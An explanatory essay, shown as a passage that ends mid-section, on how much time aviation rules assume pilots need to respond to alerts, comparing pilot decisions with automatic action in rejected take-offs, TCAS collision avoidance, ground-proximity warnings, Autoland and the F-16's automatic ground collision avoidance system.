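In 2019, the NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It wanted manufacturers of the 737 MAX and every other American-certified airliner to reconsider any assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, and to account for all the likely alerts. It also asked the FAA to develop methods for testing such assumptions and then write those methods into its rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review went further, recommending that designers remove hazards where possible instead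 of relying mainly on pilots to deal with them.

Haworth and colleagues describe what a measured response time could look like. Their proposal concerns low-speed alerts and follows the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco in 2013, where the alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact. They divide the time needed for a recovery into four parts:

$$T_a = t_1 + t_2 + t_3 + t_4$$

Here $t_1$ is the time the system takes to produce the alert, $t_2$ the time the crew takes to recognise it and complete every action, $t_3$ the time the equipment takes to respond, and $t_4$ the time the aircraft takes to return to safe flight. If these are 1, 8, 7 and 6 seconds, the alert has to sound 22 seconds before it is too late to recover. In practice some of the delays overlap, so their sum is longer than the time needed, and an engineer would draw up a detailed timeline.

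The proposal takes $t_2$ from tests with qualified crews of two or more and uses the 95th percentile instead of the average. It also asks the FAA and the industry to justify any fixed time they want to keep. If crews cannot respond in time, the designer should provide an earlier alert or automate part of the response.

This would be a clear improvement on an undocumented four seconds, but measuring the 95th percentile requires testing many crews. With 20 crews, there is a 36% chance that none belongs to the slowest 5%. A manufacturer would need 59 crews to be 95% sure of including at least one such crew.

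A more serious weakness is that Haworth and colleagues would exclude incorrect actions and failures to act from the timing data. This makes sense for measuring speed, since a crew that never takes the right action has no completion time. But a test of MCAS could then exclude a crew like Lion Air's, which countered the movement many times but never found the cause, and the 95th percentile of the remaining crews' times might look reassuringly short. A manufacturer would also need to report how many crews never took the right action, and count them as failures when it rates the hazard.

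## Engine failure during take-off: who should decide to stop

No measurements supported the response times used to certify the 737 MAX. For an engine failure during take-off, regulators specify how long they expect a pilot to need, which is at least one second. They include this time when defining V1, a speed the crew know before every take-off.

If an engine fails during take-off, the pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a speed called V1, and above it should take off on the remaining engines and come back to land. The FAA's pilot guide *Takeoff Safety* defines V1 as both the highest speed at which the pilot can begin to stop and still finish on the runway, and the lowest speed from which the aircraft can continue without the failed engine and be 35 feet (11 metres) up by the runway's end. Both limits are exact only if the aircraft is as heavy as the runway allows. A lighter aircraft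 has room to spare, but few airlines tell their crews how much, so the FAA advises pilots not to stop after V1 unless the aircraft seems unsafe or unable to fly.

Suppose an airliner reaches a V1 of 150 knots (278 km/h) with just enough runway left to stop if it brakes at a steady 3 m/s². If the pilot starts braking two seconds late and the aircraft gains 4 knots a second until then, it travels another 160 metres before the brakes come on and leaves the end of the runway at about 145 km/h.

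Inagaki estimates that a pilot has one or two seconds to respond when an engine fails just before V1. In that time the pilot has to notice the alert, work out what has happened, decide whether to stop and, if so, close the throttles.

### One second for recognition

Pilots often call V1 the decision speed. The FAA considers this misleading, because a pilot who only starts to decide at V1 will be going faster by the time the aircraft begins to slow. The decision has to come earlier, and the regulations allow for this when they define the speed. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Takeoff speeds* (2010), a manufacturer picks the speed at which an engine is assumed to fail, $V_{EF}$, and adds the speed the aircraft gains until the pilot recognises the failure and reacts. If the aircraft gains speed at a rate $a$ and the pilot takes a time $t_r$, the rule is

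$$V_1 \ge V_{EF} + a\,t_r$$

For $t_r$ the manufacturer uses the time measured in flight tests or one second, whichever is longer. If $t_r$ is one second and the aircraft is accelerating at 4 knots a second, a V1 of 150 knots allows for an engine that fails at 146 knots. If the engine fails at 148 knots, the pilot has half a second before the aircraft reaches V1.

The test pilots know they are about to stop, so they typically need a second or less to apply the brakes, close the throttles and raise the speedbrakes, wing panels that help slow the aircraft. Because an airline pilot will be less prepared, manufacturers of more recent aircraft increase the tested stopping distance by the distance the aircraft covers in two seconds. The published distance is usually 120 to 180 metres longer as a result. The FAA stresses that the extra distance is for taking these actions and gives the pilot no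 more time to decide whether to stop.

Few pilots face the decision at high speed. The FAA estimates that crews reject one take-off in 3,000, and that about 2% of those rejections begin above 120 knots. At these rates, a short-haul pilot with 80 departures a month would experience a rejection above 120 knots roughly once every 150 years.

### Measured times and overruns

In a 1970 simulator study by the airline Qantas, pilots did not know that an engine would fail just before V1. van Es (2010), in *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*, reports how long they took:

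| Interval | Under 2 s | 2–4 s | Over 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the engine failure to the first call | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| From the first call to the pilot's action | 65% | 18% | 17% |

Even if every call had come instantly, 35% of the pilots would have needed two seconds or more. The one-second allowance is therefore far too short for many crews, although the bands are too wide to show how many crews met it.

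Van Es also reports that the crews in five accidents took between 0.8 and 4 seconds to act after recognising the problem, and that four of the five took more than 2 seconds. Accidents are a biased sample, since a crew that stops promptly rarely has one. A later study at Cranfield University timed how quickly experienced airline pilots reacted to a call to stop. They reacted faster as the aircraft sped up, but their average time rose again as it approached V1, when a delay is most dangerous.

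Many airlines let only the captain reject a take-off, so when the first officer is flying, some of the delay can come from handing over the controls. Boeing recommended this rule after simulator trials in which runway margins were smallest when the first officer both called and carried out the stop. Only six trials tested that arrangement, with a Boeing captain acting as first officer, but a larger test with airline crews gave Boeing more confidence in the advice.

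Van Es examined 135 accidents and serious incidents between 1980 and 2008 in which the crew began to stop after V1. In 90% of them the aircraft could not stop on the runway. That is not the risk of stopping late, because the sample leaves out late stops that ended well. More revealing is when and why the crews decided:

| | 1980–1993 | 1994–2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Crew decided to stop only after V1 | 83% | 89% |
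| Reason had nothing to do with an engine | 77% | 82% |
| Stopping was the wrong decision | 51% | 44% |
| Stopping was the right decision | 33% | 32% |

(Van Es could not judge the remaining decisions.)

So most of these crews decided to stop when it was already too late, rather than deciding in time and acting too slowly. They often stopped because of a burst tyre or a wrongly configured aircraft. When a tyre failed at Frankfurt, one captain heard a bang and felt vibration worse than any he had known, concluded that the aircraft could not fly safely and stopped. The NTSB had warned in 1990 that simulator sessions almost always presented rejected take-offs as engine failures at V1, which left pilots less prepared for anything else.

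The FAA's review covers 97 overruns between 1959 and 2003. About a fifth involved an engine, and 55% of the crews began to stop above V1. The FAA found almost no airline flights in which the crew chose to continue and the aircraft then could not. Air Pilots' *Safety Briefing Note 17 Rejected Takeoffs* describes a more recent case, at East Midlands in 2020, in which the captain of a Boeing 737 took over from the first officer and stopped above V1 because of windshear, although the airline's procedures specifically ruled that out.

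### When automatic takeover has the lower expected loss

In 2000, Thomas Sheridan and Raja Parasuraman compared people with automation by how accurately each would decide. Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) point out that this analysis ignored speed, and that Inagaki's related model added a time limit for acting. Inagaki applied the model to an engine-failure alert during take-off. In it, the alert can be false, the pilot can misread the situation or hesitate, and each wrong or late decision carries a penalty.

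In a simplified version, an alert comes on before V1, and either a machine stops the aircraft at once or a pilot decides whether to stop. Comparing the two requires four quantities.

- $p$ is the probability that the alert is correct, so the engine really has failed.
- $h$ is the probability that the pilot chooses correctly and acts in the time left.
- $C_M$ is the average cost of failing to stop in time when the engine has failed.
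- $C_U$ is the cost of an unnecessary stop.

The machine loses only when the alert is false, so its expected loss is

$$L_{\text{auto}} = (1-p)\,C_U$$

The pilot can go wrong whether the alert is true or false:

$$L_{\text{pilot}} = (1-h)\left[\,p\,C_M + (1-p)\,C_U\,\right]$$

Setting $L_{\text{auto}} < L_{\text{pilot}}$ and rearranging gives the condition for automatic takeover:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{C_M}{C_U} > \frac{h}{1-h}$$

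The machine should act if the odds that the alert is correct, multiplied by how many times worse a missed stop is than an unnecessary one, exceed the odds that the pilot decides correctly.

The numbers below are purely illustrative. An unnecessary stop costs 1 unit and a missed one costs 10.

| Time left before V1 | $h$ | Pilot's expected loss, $p$ = 80% | Pilot's expected loss, $p$ = 20% | Machine does better if $p$ is above |
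|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 99% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 4 s | 95% | 0.41 | 0.14 | 66% |
| 2 s | 80% | 1.64 | 0.56 | 29% |
| 1 s | 40% | 4.92 | 1.68 | 6% |

Whether the pilot or the machine should decide depends on the time available and how often the alert is correct. The automatic stop has an expected loss of 0.20 if the alert is correct 80% of the time, and 0.80 if it is correct 20% of the time. At 80%, the pilot should decide with 6 seconds available, and the machine with 4 seconds or less. At 20%, the decision should pass from the pilot to the machine somewhere between 2 seconds and 1 second.

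Even a good sensor can have a low $p$, because real failures are rare. If an engine fails in this part of the take-off once in 100,000 flights and the sensor gives a false alert once in 25,000, $p$ is 20%. Cutting false alerts to one in 400,000 flights raises $p$ to 80%.

Inagaki's fuller model leads to the same pattern. He proved that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and that the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot may hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. In between, the answer depends on the situation. So neither permanent human authority nor full automation is always the safest rule.

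The simplified condition slightly underestimates the pilot, who may respond correctly to a false alert by doing nothing. If the pilot never stopped for a false alert, the right-hand side would rise by 1. With one second left, the machine would then do better when $p$ is above 14% instead of 6%, which barely changes the conclusion.

$C_M$ depends on what pilots do after missing the chance to stop. They can still continue the take-off, and the regulations require the aircraft to be able to climb away if the engine failed about a second before V1. The serious mistake is to stop late. If better training got all of these pilots to continue, $C_M$ would fall and the case for an automatic stop would weaken.

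### A clearer message or a transfer of authority?

Designers could make the decision easier for the pilot instead of handing it to a machine. The correct response to an "Engine failure" message is to stop before V1 and continue after it, so the pilot has to check the speed as well as the message. Inagaki's analysis found that if pilots are to keep authority at all times, the display should show "Go" or "Abort" directly.

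Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) tested this in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* and found the direct message more effective than the usual caution. But the advice goes out of date quickly. If "Abort" appears half a second before V1 and the pilot takes a second to obey, the stop begins too late, even though the message was right when it appeared. The researchers argued that this could affect pilots' trust in the automation and their confidence in themselves, and proposed a display that shows how soon the advice will expire.

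Inagaki reports that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than they could be when authority moved between pilot and computer. This supports the model, but the experiment was built around engine failures. It therefore provides little evidence about the other problems, such as wrongly configured aircraft, burst tyres and bird strikes, that together led to most of the late stops.

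Other laboratory experiments, in which people handled several tasks at once, gave mixed results. In one that Inagaki cites, people managed their resources more efficiently when they chose for themselves when to switch the automation on. In another, leaving the choice to people worked less well when the workload changed abruptly or unexpectedly, a situation much closer to an engine failure at 145 knots. Tired participants were also less likely to switch on automation when they needed it.

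### Machine-initiated transfer of authority

Inagaki later worked with Sheridan on the same problem in cars. Inagaki and Sheridan call an automatic takeover "machine-initiated trading of authority". If a driver has not reacted to danger, the computer must recognise the danger (probability $s$) and recognise that the driver is not braking (probability $b$). A warning also needs the driver to respond to it (probability $r$). If the computer's two judgments fail independently, the chances of preventing the accident are

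$$P_{\text{warning}} = s\,b\,r \qquad P_{\text{action}} = s\,b$$

With illustrative values of 0.95 for $s$, 0.98 for $b$ and 0.8 for $r$, the warning prevents 74% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 93%. The difference is due entirely to $r$, which falls as the available time decreases.

They also analysed a driver about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. To prevent the lane change, the computer can either ignore the steering for a moment (hard protection) or stiffen the wheel so that the driver can still push through (soft protection). Hard protection prevents the most accidents, but it also blocks a safe lane change when the computer is wrong.

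Inagaki and two colleagues tested both situations in a driving simulator. When drivers disregarded warnings, automatic action prevented accidents. Drivers readily accepted automatic braking, but did not fully accept a system that prevented them from changing lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they have failed to do, but resist one that stops them from doing what they want. The computer in these tests never made a mistake, so drivers on real roads might accept both kinds of intervention less readily.

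If pilots react in the same way, this is a problem for take-off. A machine that stopped the aircraft after an engine failure would be acting before the pilot had. But the overruns come mainly from crews who stop after V1, and preventing those would mean overruling a captain who is already closing the throttles. That could also be disastrous. Van Es judged about a third of the late stops to be correct, and a machine that refused every stop after V1 would have forced those aircraft to continue the take-off. Soft protection, such as stiffer throttles above V1, would still let the captain stop, but it would not prevent a determined captain from stopping when that was the wrong decision.

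A time-limited veto would use up most of the one or two seconds available. *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety* (Inagaki, 2005) describes an alternative, level 6.5, which Inagaki and two colleagues had added to the scale of automation. At this level, the computer acts as it tells the person what it is doing. This loses no time and makes the action less surprising, but the person can object only after it has begun.

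### Objections

The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the probabilities or how much harm each outcome would do. Engine failures near V1 are too rare to estimate $p$ reliably for each type of aircraft, and rating the harm from an overrun and a burst tyre on one scale takes judgment.

This matters much less at the extremes than in the middle. Suppose a missed stop is between 3 and 30 times as harmful as an unnecessary one. With one second left in the example, the machine does better once $p$ exceeds a threshold between 2% and 18%, and a decent alert should achieve that. With four seconds left, the threshold could be between 39% and 86%, so the model is little help. Researchers could also measure $h$. Van Es recommends adding unannounced failures to airlines' regular simulator training and recording how long pilots take. Giving the pilot permanent authority does not avoid the problem,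 since it amounts to assuming that the condition never holds.

A machine may also encounter a situation its designers did not foresee. The FAA describes a take-off on which one thrust lever stuck partway. The captain tried to stop but could not bring that engine back to idle. The aircraft was light and gaining speed fast, so he increased power on the other engine and took off. He later landed safely on one engine. An automatic system with a simple rule to stop below V1 might have kept trying to stop when stopping was not working. The condition for automatic takeover accounts for such cases only if the estimate of the machine's chance of failure includes them.

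Pritchett argues in Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* that people cannot delegate responsibility for a safe outcome. She considers it unreasonable to let automation act freely and expect people to watch for subtle errors and step in instantly, and adds that people are poor monitors. Inagaki is similarly concerned that a computer that can fail gives pilots one more thing to watch.

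Inagaki quotes the systems engineer William Rouse's reply that someone with enough attention to spare for supervising the aid could probably do the task without it. That is a good argument against making the pilot approve an automatic stop, but it does not settle who is to blame for a wrong one. Inagaki and Sheridan argue against blaming a person who had no time to act. If they are right, the manufacturer and the regulator that approved the system would have to take most of the responsibility for a mistaken automatic stop. They could accept that responsibility more easily for a function with a measured false-alarm rate than for one whose $p$ is a guess.

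### Automatic take-off in 2026

Machines already influence the decision to stop. On some aircraft an automatic voice calls V1, and most modern airliners hold back less important warnings from about 80 knots until they are well into the climb. Even a fire bell may not sound until the aircraft reaches 400 feet, or until 25 seconds after V1. By withholding the alert, the designers have in effect decided in advance that the pilot should continue.

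Automatic take-off arrived much later than automatic landing, which FlightGlobal dates to the mid-1960s. In November 2026, Brazil's aviation regulator certified the Embraer E195-E2, a regional jet, as the first commercial aircraft with an automatic take-off system. Charpentreau (2026), in *Embraer E195-E2 first certified for automatic takeoff*, reports that the system could extend the aircraft's range from short runways because it raises the nose more accurately than a pilot does by hand.

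Embraer's system performs the rotation, when the nose comes up, and the first part of the climb, according to Air Data News' *Embraer nears certification of world's first automatic takeoff system*. Pilots still steer along the runway, as Airways' *Embraer Wins Brazilian Approval for E195-E2 Automatic Takeoff* notes, so some headlines were misleading in calling this fully autonomous take-off. An aircraft rotates at or above V1, so automating the rotation does not automate the decision to stop. The FAA's proposed requirements for the system also concern automated rotation and take-off performance, as Ryan (2026) reported in October in *FAA Sets Rules for Embraer's Automatic Takeoff System*.

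## Airliners: alerts that wait for the pilot and autopilots that do not

The crew decides whether to stop during take-off, but when two airliners are about to collide in flight, a computer in the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) decides whether to climb, descend or level off and tells the crew. On many aircraft, a pilot still has to fly the manoeuvre. TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and calculates their distance and altitude from the replies.

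### Fifteen to 35 seconds

TCAS issues its alerts according to the time left, not the distance. If the other aircraft is $r$ nautical miles away and the two are closing at $c$ knots, the time to their closest approach in seconds is roughly

$$\tau = \frac{3600\,r}{c}$$

Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 720 knots therefore have 25 seconds. TCAS also calculates how soon they will be at the same altitude, and it normally issues an alert only when both times are short. Aircraft that drift together slowly can get very close while $\tau$ is still long, so TCAS also applies minimum distances.

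The first alert, "Traffic, traffic", tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare for a possible avoidance command, which follows 10 to 15 seconds later if the danger persists. The FAA describes the thresholds as a trade-off, since earlier alerts would protect more aircraft but also produce more unnecessary alerts.

TCAS assumes that the pilot starts to respond within five seconds and accelerates at a quarter of $g$ to a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute. If the command comes $T$ seconds before closest approach and the pilot takes $d$ seconds to respond, an aircraft in level flight moves vertically by

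$$h = v\left(T - d - \frac{v}{2a}\right)$$

where $v$ is 25 feet a second and $a$ is 8 feet per second squared. The last two columns of the table apply this formula to the FAA's thresholds.

| Altitude (feet) | First alert | Command | Height change, 5 s response | Height change, 10 s response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 above ground | 25 s | 15 s | 210 ft | 90 ft |
| 2,350–5,000 | 30 s | 20 s | 340 ft | 210 ft |
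| 5,000–10,000 | 40 s | 25 s | 460 ft | 340 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 | 45 s | 30 s | 590 ft | 460 ft |
| Above 20,000 | 48 s | 35 s | 710 ft | 590 ft |

Each extra second of delay reduces the height change by 25 feet. Responding five seconds late loses more than half of the height change near the ground but less than a fifth at cruising altitude, although TCAS uses the same five-second assumption at both altitudes.

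The assumed response also affects whether TCAS tells the pilot to climb or descend. TCAS uses it to predict how much separation each manoeuvre would give, and generally picks the one that gives more. If the other aircraft then manoeuvres unexpectedly, TCAS may strengthen or reverse the command. The international standard allows only 2.5 seconds to respond to these follow-up commands, according to the *TCAS RA pilot compliance online assessment tool User guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. The time is presumably this short because the pilot is already flying the first manoeuvre.

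### Late responses and missing ones

Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, examined how pilots responded to TCAS commands in a year of radar recordings from the busiest European airspace. The recordings included 1,176 first commands that lasted at least eight seconds. By a strict count, 38% of aircraft were complying after eight seconds. Among commands that lasted at least 12 seconds, 55% were complying after 12 seconds.

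The strict count is unfair to some pilots. A level aircraft needs 3.1 seconds to accelerate to the commanded rate, so a pilot who takes the full five seconds to respond has not quite reached that rate after eight. A pilot who has to go from descending at 1,500 feet a minute to climbing at the same rate needs about 11 seconds in total. Michalski and Drozdowski therefore added a more lenient method, which counts aircraft as compliant if they are changing their vertical speed as fast as TCAS expects. This raised compliance at eight seconds to 55%, but compliance was no higher at 12 seconds (54%).

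Compliance depended heavily on the command. These are the lenient results after eight seconds:

| Command | Followed | Too weak | No response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 30% | 41% | 24% |
| Descend | 34% | 35% | 23% |
| Level off from a descent | 69% | 23% | 3% |
| Level off from a climb | 62% | 32% | 2% |

(The remaining pilots overdid the manoeuvre or went the wrong way.)

Sixty-three pilots had not responded to a climb or descend command at eight seconds. For 41 of them the command was still active at 12 seconds, and none of the 41 was following it properly. Thirty-six had still not responded, four had moved the wrong way and one was responding too weakly. If the pilots had merely been slow, many should have been complying by then, so a slightly earlier command would probably have done little for this group.

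Late responses were more of a problem when TCAS told a climbing aircraft to level off. The strict method classed 42% of these responses as opposite to the command after eight seconds. Among commands that lasted at least 16 seconds, it classed 14% as opposite at the 16-second point. Most of these pilots had been climbing or descending fast when the command came and were slow to level off.

Pilots flew more than half of the reversed and strengthened commands incorrectly, even though prompt action matters most for these commands and the assumed response time is half as long. Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate the pilots' reasons, and radar recordings cannot show whether a pilot had the other aircraft in sight.

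### Why pilots check before they obey

Pritchett and Hansman (1997), in *Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands*, cite questionnaires from 1993, in the early years of TCAS, in which pilots reported intentionally not following 24.7% of its commands. In the paper's simulator experiment, with aircraft approaching closely spaced parallel runways, participants did not follow the commands of a modified TCAS in 40% of the approaches, which led to more losses of separation.

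Later figures vary, partly because they measure different things. In a survey of 3,800 pilots for *TCAS RA Not Followed*, by EUROCONTROL and the airlines' trade association IATA, respondents had not followed 15% of commands. In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied for an average of 96.6% of each command's duration, but complied fully in only 68% of simulator runs. Despite the high average, even a short lapse can matter a great deal if it comes in the opening seconds.

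Pritchett and Hansman suggest that pilots check a command because they doubt the system will work, think it lacks information they have, or trust their own judgment more. Checking takes time even when the pilot then obeys. Pilots also have few chances to build trust in the system. The European recordings contain about one command for every 7,000 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive one roughly every nine years.

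Many of those commands will seem unnecessary. TCAS has no data on whether a climbing aircraft is about to level off 1,000 feet below another one, so it may command the crew to do what they already planned. According to *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, an article in Airbus's safety magazine *Safety First*, 65% of the commands in the European data were to level off. Some of these are nuisance activations, which give pilots a reason to doubt the next command.

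In the EUROCONTROL and IATA survey, the main reason for not following a command was that the pilot had seen the other aircraft (45% of cases). The FAA's guidance allows this if a definite sighting lets the crew ensure separation. But IATA and EUROCONTROL's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022) warns pilots not to assume that the aircraft they can see is the one that triggered TCAS.

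Ignoring a command also affects the other crew. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one aircraft is told to climb and the other to descend. If one crew does nothing, the other has to manoeuvre further. If one crew goes the wrong way, both aircraft may climb or both may descend. Both descended over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, when one crew followed the air traffic controller's instruction to descend instead of the TCAS command to climb. The collision killed 71 people. Pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise.

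Pritchett and Hansman tried to win pilots' agreement with alerts by showing the rule behind them on the traffic display. Twelve people, none of them airline pilots, had to indicate when an aircraft on a parallel approach was veering towards them. When alerts followed a simple rule based on a forbidden zone between the runways, participants reacted significantly closer in time to the alert if the display showed the zone. The evidence was inconclusive for a better but more complicated rule, so the most effective alerts may be the hardest for pilots to check.

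### Two seconds, if the pilot responds

Ground-proximity warnings pose a similar problem, but the hazard is terrain rather than another aircraft. The enhanced system compares the aircraft's position with a database of terrain and runways and issues alerts such as "Terrain, terrain" or the more urgent "Pull up". Its manufacturer, Honeywell, collected recordings from more than 18 million flights between 1997 and mid-2012. Darby (2012), in *À la Mode*, reports that the most common response time was two seconds for all four kinds of alert that Honeywell compared.

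Honeywell's analyst, Yasuo Ishihara, had expected pilots to react much sooner to "Terrain, pull up" and to warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. He had also expected them to respond to "Pull up" more often than to other alerts, but they responded to most alerts at very similar rates.

The two-second figure describes only the pilots who responded. Ishihara counted a response when the nose rose by more than 1.4 degrees, and the recording stopped ten seconds after the alert, so the data do not distinguish a pilot who pulled up after 12 seconds from one who never did. The recordings also omit the date, time and weather. Many of the alerts may have come in clear daylight, when procedures did not require pilots to respond if they could see that the aircraft was safe.

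The number of flights also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. IATA's *Performance assessment of pilot response to Enhanced Ground Proximity Warning System (EGPWS)* (2019) uses the same data, and no bar in its charts represents more than 400 responses. Some of these may not have been responses to the alerts. Two-thirds of the alerts for an excessive descent rate came below 200 feet, where a pilot who ignores the alert will soon raise the nose to land anyway.

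The most common response time is also a poor guide to how many pilots take more than ten seconds, and Honeywell's recorder would have missed all of those responses. If response times follow a lognormal curve that peaks at two seconds, 0.3% of pilots take that long when the spread parameter $\sigma$ is 0.5, but 35% do when it is 1.09.

Britain's Civil Aviation Authority found better evidence that pilots react to real danger when it studied British operators in 2005–06. Flight International's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* reports that flight recorders captured 12 genuine urgent warnings, and all 12 crews reacted well within the expected time. But 12 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 22%. False and nuisance warnings were about seven times as common as genuine ones, and the authority feared that crews would learn to hesitate as a result.

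Airlines can prevent some of these warnings. In Honeywell's data, 44% of the alerts from the terrain database occurred because the database did not contain the destination runway. Often the airline had not installed the latest version. Faulty radio altimeters were the main cause of false alerts about low terrain clearance. Fixing such problems could increase pilots' trust more than making the warnings louder.

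### Letting the autopilot fly the command

On a conventional airliner, the pilot has to disconnect the autopilot before following a TCAS avoidance command. Airbus developed an autopilot mode that follows the command automatically, because pilots often manoeuvred too weakly, too sharply or not at all. The first traffic alert arms this mode, and the avoidance command activates it. The autopilot then flies at a vertical speed just inside the range that TCAS requires. When the danger has passed, it heads back towards the selected altitude. The pilot can disconnect it at any time.

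The autopilot takes over the avoidance manoeuvre automatically, and the pilot can override it. Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews left the autopilot on for 91% of avoidance commands. If commands occurred at the rate in the European recordings and flights averaged eight hours, that many flights would produce only about 150 commands. The 91% figure shows that most crews accept the function, but it does not measure how quickly the aircraft responded or how much separation they gained.

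The evidence for a safety benefit comes mainly from models. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, a European air traffic research partnership, modelled automatic responses on every aircraft with TCAS and found significant benefits if the response began within four seconds. That is only one second faster than the response time assumed in TCAS's design, and by the formula above, one second makes a difference of just 25 feet. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from aircraft responding reliably rather than from the autopilot reacting faster.

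Simulator results are more mixed. Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic avoidance increased the share of runs with full compliance, but greatly reduced compliance when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. The European radar study found no clear difference between Airbus and Boeing aircraft, but it did not separate aircraft with the automatic function from those without it.

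Still, the case for automation is stronger here than for an engine failure during take-off, because an unnecessary manoeuvre usually does little harm. Early FAA studies found that 90% of commands required a height change of less than 300 feet. As an illustration, suppose pilots respond correctly to 75% of commands and a collision is 1,000 times as harmful as an unnecessary manoeuvre. Under the condition for automatic takeover in the take-off example, the machine then does better than pilots do if more than 0.3% of its commands are necessary. How quickly pilots respond barely affects this result, because most of the failures in the example come from missing or incorrect responses.

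The calculation assumes that the command is sound and the autopilot carries it out correctly. The FAA's safety studies predicted that TCAS would cause some near-collisions but cut the total by more than 90%. IATA and EUROCONTROL therefore want pilots to monitor the autopilot and take control if it does not reach the required vertical speed. A pilot who takes over ten seconds after the command can still change height by about 340 feet if the command came 25 seconds before closest approach, but by only 90 feet if it came 15 seconds before, so the pilot is a poor backup near the ground.

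Ground-proximity warnings are harder to automate in this way. Many come just before landing, and 57% of the low-clearance alerts in Honeywell's data were false. An autopilot that acted on every warning would abandon many safe landings. Some fighters and light aircraft do have automatic ground avoidance, however.

Airbus has also reduced the need for avoidance commands. If a traffic alert sounds when an aircraft is about to level off, another autopilot function slows its climb or descent early. This makes TCAS less likely to issue an unnecessary avoidance command, and nobody has to react quickly.

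### When nobody may be able to respond

A pilot who has lost consciousness cannot respond to an alert. In 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 failed to pressurise after take-off from Cyprus. The crew misinterpreted the warning horn and passed out, and the aircraft flew on autopilot until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board.

Emergency descent functions are meant to prevent this. One version, on some Cirrus light aircraft with Garmin avionics, displays "Are you alert?" when the autopilot is flying at high altitude and nobody has touched the avionics controls for several minutes. The pilot can answer by pressing a button. If the pilot does not respond, the system gives stronger warnings about a minute apart, and then the autopilot descends to thicker air.

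Waiting several minutes avoids interrupting a pilot who is simply sitting still. But at 25,000 feet a person without oxygen typically has only three to five minutes of useful consciousness, so the pilot may be unable to fly by the time the automatic descent begins. The descent can still save the pilot's life, and the pilot may recover at the lower altitude. In pressurised aircraft, a sensor can detect the loss of cabin pressure directly, so the system does not have to rely on the pilot's silence as a sign of it.

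The FAA first approved Garmin's Autoland in 2020. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start by itself if the pilot appears to be incapacitated. It chooses an airport, broadcasts by radio what it is going to do, lands and stops on the runway. A pilot who recovers can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot.

Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system started automatically, announced over the radio that the pilot was incapacitated, and landed the aircraft safely near Denver. But the operator said that both pilots were conscious, had put on their oxygen masks and had chosen to leave the system on.

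## Fighter aircraft: recovery after the last moment a pilot could act

An emergency descent function can take several minutes to check whether the pilot is awake, but a fighter in a steep dive can hit the ground within seconds. Its pilot may be unconscious or unsure which way is up. According to Air Force Magazine, flying a working aircraft into the ground caused 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic recovery system in September 2014.

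Engineers had already given the F-16 six warning systems against this kind of accident, known as controlled flight into terrain, but the accident rate per flight hour had not changed, partly because the warnings came too often. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to ignore them or switched them off. A warning also cannot help a pilot who has passed out because a hard turn has drained blood from the brain. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) cites research that puts the total incapacitation at 28 seconds. An aircraft descending at 500 feet a second would lose 14,000 feet (4,300 metres) in that time.

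The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control and flies the recovery itself. Like automatic braking in a car, it can activate later than a warning would have to. Its designers set it to activate only once a pilot who intended to recover would already have started.

### From terrain map to pull-up

Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, and Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, describe how the system works:

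1. The computer continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now. The prediction includes a short delay, the roll, the pull-up and the climb, and allows for the aircraft's weight, configuration and thrust.
2. It locates the aircraft on a digital terrain map and scans the ground ahead. It keeps only the highest point in each band of distance, which reduces the landscape to a simple profile.
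3. It compares the predicted recovery with the profile, adding an allowance for errors, to find the latest moment at which a recovery could start and still clear the ground.
4. If that moment arrives, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
5. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the aircraft is clear.

Before the system takes over, two arrow-shaped marks called chevrons converge on the pilot's head-up display, and a warning sounds.

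Keeping only the highest points is cautious, but it can trigger a recovery for a hill that the aircraft would have passed to one side. The scan must therefore be only as wide as needed to catch real obstacles. The F-22 programme kept the automatic pull-up but replaced the terrain scan with a preset altitude. This is simpler, but a fast, steep dive takes far more height to recover from than a shallow one, so no single altitude suits both.

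Predicting the recovery also takes a lot of computing. Altunkaya and Özkol propose a mathematical limit on the controls, calculated from only the aircraft's current state. In F-16 simulations, their design avoided the ground in 849 of 850 dives.

### Why preventing collisions comes last

Skoog lists three design criteria in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and prevent collisions. This order seems backwards, since preventing collisions is the only reason to install the system.

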